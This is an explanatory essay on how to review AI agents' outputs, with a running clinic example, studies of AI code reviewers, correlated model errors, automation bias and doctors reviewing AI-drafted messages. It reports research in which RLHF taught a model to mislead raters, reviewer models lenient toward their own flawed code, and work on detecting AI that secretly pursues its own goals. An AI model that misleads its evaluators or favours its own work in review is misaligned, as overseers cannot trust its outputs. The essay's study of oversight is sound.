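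These reviews should be in addition to the usual ones, so that every output still gets the reviewer the router chose for it. Alves and colleagues propose instead that the system periodically give each analyst randomly selected cases, which allows a fair comparison between analysts and provides new training data as their behaviour changes. Their own method learned from four months of simulated history in which every alert went to a randomly chosen analyst. A team that has always routed by reputation has no such history, so it should start collecting random reviews before it trains a router.

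## Outputs that no single reviewer can judge

Routing works best when one person can judge the whole output. The clinic's prescription page draws on programming, security, pharmacy and privacy law, and nobody at the clinic knows all four. A mixed panel could read everything, but the pharmacist would spend hours on database code. The clinic could instead give each expert only the part they understand, or ask each one a question narrow enough to answer with confidence.

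### Dividing an output among experts

To divide a review, someone splits the output into parts, sends each part to a person who knows the subject, and combines the verdicts. The simplest rule is to accept the output only if every part passes, but this can miss errors in how the parts fit together.

Suppose the clinic adds a medicine that can damage the kidneys, so patients who take it need a blood test every six months. The agent writes a table that lists the medicine and its test interval, and code that looks up the patient's latest test and approves the request if the test is recent enough. The pharmacist finds the table correct, and the programmer confirms that the code refuses patients whose test is out of date, so both approve the work.

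The code never checks the patient's kidney test result. The pharmacist assumed the software would hold back a request after an abnormal result, and the programmer assumed a clinician would already have stopped the medicine. A patient whose test last week showed failing kidneys can therefore order more of it.

People who handle real test results make similar assumptions about each other. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed about who should follow up a result. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes an attempt to fix this by notifying two clinicians of each abnormal result. Follow-up became less common because each clinician believed the other would act. It improved when the radiologist also passed on the result directly, for example by phone. Sending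 the whole output to both of the clinic's experts could fail in the same way unless one of them is responsible for the connection between the parts.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed review

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS had activated, which is software meant to stop the aircraft's nose from rising too far in certain conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the authorities of nine other countries or regions, then examined how the FAA had approved the flight controls.

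JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that the approval process dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their cumulative effects and interactions between systems. Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted, which were so fragmented that the review team found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. MCAS became much more powerful during development, but Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments to match.

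Some of the problems involved both the engineers' work and the pilots'. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews on the two flights did not do this as expected. The description of MCAS had also been removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

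JATR members recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its crew. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), during the later review of its redesign, Boeing had to explain how its analysis of the whole aircraft fitted with its analyses of individual systems, and how a separate bottom-up analysis confirmed them. Boeing also submitted an integrated safety assessment, which the board accepted.

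### What an integrating reviewer checks

An integrating reviewer is responsible for how the parts work together. They need the authority to send questions back to each expert, but don't need to know pharmacy as well as the pharmacist. JATR's findings suggest most of these checks.

| What to check | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about other parts | The pharmacist expects the software to stop requests after an abnormal result. Which line of code does that? |
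| The meaning of shared information | Is the date of a test the day the patient gave blood or the day the result arrived? |
| Combinations | What happens if a patient takes two medicines with different test intervals? |
| Later changes | Did the agent edit the code after the pharmacist approved the table? |
| Effects on people | If the page refuses a request, will the patient phone the clinic or just stop taking the medicine? |

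Each expert can begin by writing down, next to their approval, what they are relying on someone else to handle. The integrating reviewer then looks for the line of code or the named person that handles each item. In the blood test example, the reviewer would find that the code the pharmacist was relying on doesn't exist and that nobody had asked the clinician the programmer was relying on.

Experts won't notice all of their own assumptions, so the integrating reviewer should also follow a few invented patients through the whole system, including one with an abnormal result.

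Even a person whose only task is to check a connection can miss a gap in it. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked people who had read a film review to make true or false claims about it and support each one with smaller claims and quotations. Other readers added quotations against the claims. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step at a time and decided, for example, whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. A claim passed only if every step passed.

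Under the rule that Ought used to study the mistakes, nine of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed. Ought warns that the results changed a lot with the threshold for passing a step, so these error rates are rough. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and none of the smaller claims connected the excitement to the politics. As with the clinic's missing check, everything on the page is correct and the problem is an omission.

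### Work that resists division

The person or program that splits the work can also leave out the question that matters most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine subtasks. People without specialist training answered the subtasks the model was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual questions that required a search.

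Splitting the questions into subtasks brought no gain on any of three sets of questions about deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about the suspicious behaviour. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. The experiment used fewer than 200 questions from eight collections, so the figure for any one collection is imprecise, but the gardening example still shows how a split can go wrong.

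Some research is hard to divide even for someone who understands the question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. The agents' experiments would feed into an overall assessment of whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. A team could split that assessment into smaller questions, but many of these would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different, more capable one. Splitting helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it unresolved whether they are.

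Combining the answers is also difficult, because the pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are wrong whenever it is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Ten experts could each review one paper, correctly describe its uncertainty and approve it, yet the overall conclusion would be stated with far too much confidence.

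Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without running an experiment or estimating how often such failures would occur. The arithmetic also applies outside alignment research. A reviewer who combines the parts should ask which single assumption, if false, would undermine several of them. Relying on a few key papers would make the shared assumptions easier to trace, but the team would have to trust whoever chose the papers.

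### What a specialist's "no" reveals

An expert who can't give the right answer can sometimes still rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

Suppose the clinic has an agent that reads patients' letters and decides whether each problem concerns the heart, lungs, kidneys or skin. For each letter, the clinic picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the problem is in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, called a full label. A "no" from the heart specialist shows that the agent was wrong if it chose "heart". If it chose "lungs", the "no" doesn't show whether it was right, because three fields are still possible.

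Over many letters, these "no" answers reveal the agent's accuracy. Let *K* be the number of options and *A* the accuracy. When the agent is right, it has always avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The agent therefore chooses the ruled-out option in a share (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1) of these cases. If *q* is the share in which it avoids that option, then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and rearranging gives

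*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and *q* = 0.92, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. The specialists caught an error in 8% of cases, and since they catch only a third of the agent's errors this way, the agent was wrong in about 24%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full label, so the clinic needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* full labels, it needs *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) "no" answers. For 100 full labels, that is 100 × (1 + 2/0.76), or about 363. Either set gives a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points.

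One specialist in four would say "yes", so getting 363 "no" answers would take about 484 questions and also give the clinic about 121 full labels. Yin and colleagues combine both kinds of answer, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Combined this way, the answers to the 484 narrow questions would be worth about 221 full labels.

### How well partial verdicts work

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on multiple-choice questions answered by small OpenAI models. They compared estimates from 300 "no" answers with those from 300 full labels (120 of each for the science questions). The table gives the average of three runs, with the typical standard error of a single run.

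| Questions | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from "no" answers | Estimate from full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 92.9% ± 1.5 |
| Mixed subjects | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.3% ± 2.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 64.2% ± 4.4 |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 47.6% ± 2.9 |

Estimates from "no" answers are close to the true figures on average, but a single run can be far off. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, combining "no" answers with full labels gave a standard error of 0.73 points, compared with 0.96 for full labels alone. The method worked poorly on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the AI was right only about a fifth of the time. At that accuracy, it takes about 71 "no" answers to replace one full label, according to the formula.

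No human specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues already had the correct answers and generated each "no" by picking a wrong option at random. The tests therefore confirm that the mathematics works when specialists never make mistakes about their own fields, but they provide no evidence of how often real specialists make such mistakes.

Even occasional mistakes by reviewers can distort the estimate of an agent's accuracy. Suppose the clinic's specialists fail to recognise a problem from their own field 10% of the time, whether or not the agent got it right. Some of their "no" answers would then rule out the correct option, and an agent with a true accuracy of 76% would appear to be only 69% accurate. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing methods that could be adapted to account for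 these problems.

The method also needs a fixed list of options that contains the right answer. The letter-sorting agent has such a list, but nobody can list every way the prescription page might be wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be turned into a list, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part.

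The result is an estimate of the agent's overall accuracy, which can help the clinic decide whether to use the agent at all. It is little help in checking a particular letter, because a randomly chosen "no" exposes only one wrong answer in three. To check a letter the agent has sent to the heart clinic, it would be better to ask the heart specialist.

### Non-experts with AI help

A team that can't find enough experts might hope to use non-experts assisted by an AI system instead. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test this, called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end.

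Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from exams in many subjects, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
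| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model outperformed both the model alone and people without it, but the experiment was small and easier than the full design. It used existing answer keys instead of live experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. The results cover four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded from each group one person who had outperformed the model without help.

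Participants may also have improved without learning to judge the model's answers. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies a model that is right 66% of the time on the rest will score 76%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly after a longer conversation with the model. They suggest that people's own knowledge explains part of the gain, in which case the benefit will shrink as models become more knowledgeable.

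Their experiment used questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few of the 192 participants could answer unaided. Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted an older OpenAI model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

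Later studies also found that people have trouble overruling an AI. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) goes beyond multiple-choice questions by having a non-expert guide a model as it writes a document. An expert who took no part in the writing then judges how well the document matches what the non-expert wanted.

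The kind of help an AI assistant gives a reviewer also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. So if the clinic's web programmer has to check a dose without the pharmacist, an assistant should show them the medicine's strength as stated by the manufacturer, to compare with the code, instead of telling them the dose is correct.

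## AI systems as specialist reviewers

An AI system could review the prescription page directly, instead of helping the web programmer check the dose. It would be cheap enough to run on every output, and the clinic could set up separate AI reviewers for doses, permissions and privacy. How much this would help depends on which failures these reviewers catch and whether they miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code.

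### Making an AI reviewer a specialist

The simplest way to make an AI system a specialist reviewer is to give it a narrow instruction, such as "list who can open each page". *Broken by Default* (2026) gives some idea of how well this can work. It asked models to review the security of 89 programs, each written by the model reviewing it and proved vulnerable by a mathematical solver. The models flagged 70 (79%), so they could recognise most of the flaws they had just introduced. But a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%, because all of them were vulnerable.

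A team can also give the reviewer tools, such as a security scanner or a way to run tests. Scanners can miss vulnerabilities too. In the same study, the widely used scanner CodeQL detected none of the 90 vulnerable programs it examined.

To check the dose and the retention period, the reviewer needs the manufacturer's leaflet and the privacy statute. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar that searches for relevant background and gives it to the model along with the code change. This supplies missing context, but a model that has the whole statute may still overlook the clause that sets when the two years begin.

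The most expensive option is to train an AI reviewer on one class of failure. OpenAI took an early step in this direction in 2024 with CriticGPT, which it trained to criticise code, partly on programs in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, and the evaluations below mostly test general models, so they provide little evidence of what such training would add today.

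### One broad pass or several narrow ones

The clinic could ask one AI reviewer to look for any problem, or run four narrow reviews and merge their findings. The narrow reviews are less likely to overlook privacy, but the merged findings will include the false alarms from all four.

The closest evidence comes from repeating a broad review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a defect that the project later fixed. A model either reviewed the change once, or reviewed it and then looked again for bugs it had missed. With the second look, the share of defects found rose from 23% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and from 29% to 33% for GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 gain could be chance. The share of useful comments also rose. The two methods began with different instructions, so the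 second look may not explain the whole gain.

Song also cites contrary evidence from his own earlier work, in which repeated rounds of review by one model produced 62% more false alarms and found no more errors. A fair test of narrow reviews would compare four of them with four broad reviews of the same outputs.

The merged findings then need checking, preferably one at a time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined an AI system that judged many criticisms of a scientific paper in one conversation. Its early judgements influenced later ones. On one paper, it rated three similar concerns as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, although experts had consistently called them marginal. Starting a new conversation for each finding avoids this, but the model must then reread the output each time.

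### What AI reviewers catch in ordinary code

Pereira and colleagues break down their results by type and severity of defect. These are the results for the two best models after a second look.

| Defects | Number | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and control flow | 144 | 36% | 34% |
| Connections between components | 19 | 30% | 37% |
| High severity | 56 | 46% | 49% |
| Medium severity | 105 | 27% | 26% |
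| Low severity | 13 | 26% | 31% |

Finding about a third of the defects is still useful, because all of them had escaped whatever review the projects did before merging. The models also had only the changed lines and a description to work from, and couldn't run anything. However, the fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Only seven of the benchmark's 174 defects came from misunderstood or missing requirements. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven, and GPT-5-mini found one. None of the 174 was classed as a concurrency or security defect, so the results don't show how often AI reviewers catch failures like the clinic's duplicate orders or exposed records.

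Helpful comments are a poor sign that a reviewer catches defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8% of the known defects, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. The 78% figure is itself uncertain, since it ranged from 58% to 98% depending on the judge.

Newer models did poorly on a harder test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review agents' finished code for requests in real Python projects. Each wrong solution had a correct counterpart, written by the same agent for the same request. The reviewers judged the solutions separately and could write and run tests. Overall, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

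| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra caught the most wrong code, but it rejected correct code just as often, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling the two apart. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, its rejections were correct about 75% of the time and its approvals about 54%. Its rejections are therefore worth following up, but its approvals are very weak evidence that the code is correct.

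The reviewers did poorly even though they could run tests. Their own tests ran in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. A reviewer that misreads a request will probably write tests that repeat the mistake. For most of the agents, the most common failure was breaking something the request had not mentioned, which a reviewer can easily overlook when comparing the code with the request.

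An agent had already submitted the wrong solutions in this test as finished, so the easy mistakes were mostly gone, but the mistakes that remained are the kind that reach a reviewer in practice. The results are hard to reconcile with Monperrus's claim that agents can take over detecting defects, at least when the reviewing agent gives one overall verdict.

### Security audits, from Copilot to PHP

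A commercial AI reviewer did poorly in an early security test. Amro and Alalfi reported in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (September 2025) that they gave GitHub Copilot's reviewer, then in preview, seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly on spelling and style. It missed SQL injection even in a short example written to demonstrate it. In one web application, it reviewed 1,011 files and commented only on a typing error.

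Some of these pull requests were far larger than normal, which may have made the reviewer look worse. The instruction also seems to have affected what Copilot found. Copilot's reviewer skipped a configuration file in a mobile app because it did not support the file type, but Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in that file when asked to review it.

By October 2026, AI-assisted audits were finding serious flaws in some of the most widely used software. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that affected every version since 2012. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the problem before attackers did.

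People had already noticed one flaw during an outside security audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, partly because the options might break other software, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server. Few developers understood that part of PHP well enough to help. Work stalled until August 2026, when AI companies' reviews caused alarm.

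One of the 2024 auditors, Mihail Kirov, tells his side in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. He had reported two problems in that part of PHP, one of which the audit recorded only as a crash. In 2026, three separate teams needed just six weeks to work out how to attack servers through the same defect. (Tolmo sells an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses.)

Ordinary review missed the problem for about twelve years, a human specialist found part of it, and the later audits established how dangerous it was. A detection table that only marked the problem as "found" would omit that last step. The case also gives no detection rate, because we can't tell from it how many other flaws the audits missed or how many false alarms they raised. Developers who knew PHP's internals were still needed to choose a fix that would not break other people's software.

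### Whether reviewers share the author's blind spots

If an agent misunderstands a dose, a reviewer built on the same model may misunderstand it too. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that models favour their own work even when nobody tells them who wrote it. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they were more lenient with their own work whether it was right or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models' wrong code.

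Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies.

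Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is how often two models agree, and *c*ₑ is how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but they answered independently. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every answer.) Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so *c*ₑ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

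Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, because good judges resemble good models. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

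These studies used models that are now old, but the pattern persists. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

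*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which for these three comes to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all appear to be wrong on the same questions.

Reviewers have to be accurate as well as different from one another. Adding weaker models to a group of judges made the group's errors more independent but did not make its majority vote more accurate. The three strong judges were right 93.3% of the time, and a mixed group of 11 was right 91.5%.

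The same is true of code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems, and rewrite them if necessary, without running them.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

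The weaker model improved its own work by reviewing it, but when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it corrected three and made 13 correct ones wrong. Claude may have raised GPT-5.5's results largely by solving the problems again. A team should therefore be wary of letting a reviewer change the output and should ask it to report failures instead.

In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so here too the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

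A second AI reviewer should come from another developer and be at least as capable as the author, and the team should measure how often the two reviewers miss the same failures. If both tend to miss a class of failure, a person with the relevant knowledge is a better choice for it. Evidence that doctors and AI models make different diagnostic mistakes supports this, but a second web programmer would probably miss the dose error just as the models might.

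### What happens when a person reads the AI's review first

Kamalı and colleagues base their remark that AI assistance turns up minor problems on a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They started each review from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a complete list of the planted problems presented as an AI's work.

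| | No AI review | GPT-4's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They reported more minor problems but no more of the deliberately planted ones, which independent developers rated as more serious. There was no sign that the AI saved time, though the differences in time could be due to chance.

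GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who read those reviews reached only 50%. If the developers had worked separately, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, the combined lists would have contained about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). The gap suggests that reading GPT-4's review stopped people from finding problems they would otherwise have found. The 71% is probably too high, because some problems are hard for both GPT-4 and people. Still, the result supports Tufano and colleagues' advice to show the AI's review only after the person has finished.

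However, Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing existing comments. The comments helped them find particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI comment about permissions might likewise remind the clinic's programmer to check them. Many developers at WirelessCar preferred to see the AI's review first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, but that doesn't show that they found more problems.

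Studies in companies give little reason to expect AI reviewers to save time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), pull requests took longer to close after an AI reviewer was introduced, and people wrote about as many comments as before. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which AI-written corrections slowed reviewers down because they felt obliged to check the corrections too. Meta then hid the corrections unless a reviewer chose to open them.

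All of these tools are older than today's models. A better AI reviewer would leave fewer failures for people to find, but it might also make people less inclined to look for them.

### Which failures AI can screen

An AI reviewer can screen for a class of failure if it catches enough of those failures, with few enough false alarms, that specialists can spend less time on that class. The evidence comes closest to supporting this use for well-known security flaws. For most other classes, AI can raise objections for someone to follow up, but an AI review that finds nothing doesn't justify skipping the specialist.

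| Failure | Useful first step for an AI reviewer | Who still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known security flaws, such as SQL injection | Search every output for each flaw by name | A security engineer, for reported flaws and sensitive code |
| Logic errors in the changed lines | Report suspected errors with reasons | A programmer who knows the project |
| Duplicate orders | List steps that could overlap | Someone who understands concurrency |
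| Exposed records | List who can open each page | A security engineer who knows the clinic's rules |
| Wrong dose | Compare each figure with the manufacturer's leaflet | A pharmacist |
| Retention period | Find every time limit and the law that applies | A privacy lawyer |
| Misunderstood request | Point out ambiguous wording | Whoever asked for the work |

The evaluations above did not test most of the suggestions in the middle column, and none measured how often an AI reviewer catches a wrong dose or an unlawful retention period. The clinic could find out by planting such failures in its own outputs. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the reviewing model, and also when it changed the agent, because a reviewer that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's.

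## Whether one generalist's approval gives false assurance

An approval gives false assurance when it raises people's confidence in an output more than the reviewer's detection rate justifies. This can happen even if the reviewer was careful and honest. The clinic's web programmer approved the prescription page, meaning only that the code looked fine, but the clinic's manager may assume that the approval covers the dose too and that the page is safe to launch.

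### How much an approval is worth

Suppose 10% of changes contain a certain flaw. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 have the flaw and 900 don't. A reviewer who catches 3% of such flaws and raises no false alarms stops three changes and approves the other 997. Of those, 97 still have the flaw, so the probability that an approved change has it is 97/997, or 9.7%, barely lower than the 10% before review.

A reviewer who catches 46% stops 46 changes and approves 954, of which 54 have the flaw. The probability falls to 54/954, or 5.7%. These two detection rates come from the experiment in which Braz and colleagues asked some developers, but not others, to look for security issues. (The exact rate for the instructed group, 19 out of 41, gives 5.6%.)

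If *p* is the share of changes with the flaw and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that an approved change still has the flaw is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The formula can also be used to calculate what share of flaws the reviewer must catch to justify the manager's confidence. For an approved change to have only a 1% chance of containing the flaw, the reviewer would have to catch about 91% of such flaws.

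False alarms make an approval weaker evidence that a change is sound. If a reviewer rejects a share *d* of flawed changes and a share *f* of sound ones, its approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). In Cuadron and Gupta's test of AI reviewers, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of the wrong code but rejected 58% of the correct code. If 10% of changes were wrong, 9.6% of those it approved would still be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 caught only 23% of the wrong code, but it rejected so little correct code that the figure would be 8.5%.

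The same approval can be evidence against one class of failure and almost no evidence against another. This table uses the invented detection rates for the clinic's generalist and assumes each failure has a 10% chance of being present before review.

| Failure | Generalist's detection rate | Probability after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 60% | 4.3% |
| Record access | 15% | 8.6% |
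| Dose | 5% | 9.5% |
| Retention | 5% | 9.5% |

If the four failures occur independently, the chance that the page contains at least one falls from 34% to 28%. Most of that improvement comes from the duplicate order.

### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

Primary-care doctors are generalists within medicine, and some now review AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues tested how well they do this in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

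On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the errors in each flawed draft, so the poor result was not due to one unusually hard case. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The gap between the doctors' trust and their performance makes their approval misleading. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed. If the doctors sent all the sound drafts and two-thirds of the flawed ones, about 16% of the replies they approved still contained the error. The review helped, but a patient would be wrong to assume that a doctor's approval makes a serious error very unlikely.

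The simulation was small, and its four errors don't cover everything that might go wrong in a reply. It also had no comparison group of doctors reviewing drafts by a human colleague, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from trusting AI. Doctors might miss many of the same errors in a nurse's draft.

When AI drafts replies to real patient messages, doctors do have errors to catch. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors. The AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers compared the drafts with what doctors would write, but did not measure how many errors doctors miss when they review them.

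### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it. If it affects reviewers, a detection rate measured on human work will overstate how often they catch failures in agents' work, and their approvals will give even less assurance than calculated.

In an older TechTarget article about AI-drafted patient messages, the researcher Bitterman called human review essential but warned that doctors who came to rely on the drafts could miss harmful errors. Recchia and colleagues (2025) and Xu and colleagues (2026) have since found in experiments that people struggle to overrule an AI system when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that programmers reviewing agents' work approved more and commented less as they saw more of it.

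That last finding may reflect reasonable trust, since a reviewer who has read 50 good changes from an agent is right to expect the next one to be good too. This expectation becomes a bias only if it leads the reviewer to overlook a failure they would otherwise have caught. A team could test for this by planting the same failures in similar changes and labelling half of the changes as human work and half as an agent's.

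Often the only person who reviews an agent's work is the one who asked for it. This was true of 40.1% of the agent pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no more independent review than that. Such a reviewer may also miss a failure because they caused it. If the clinic's developer mistakenly told the agent to keep requests for ten years, the developer will see ten years in the settings file and think it is correct.

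### Outputs that persuade the people who check them

Developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers. This rewards answers that seem right to the rater, which are usually but not always right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with only a few minutes per answer. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The models are so old that the study is now best read as history.

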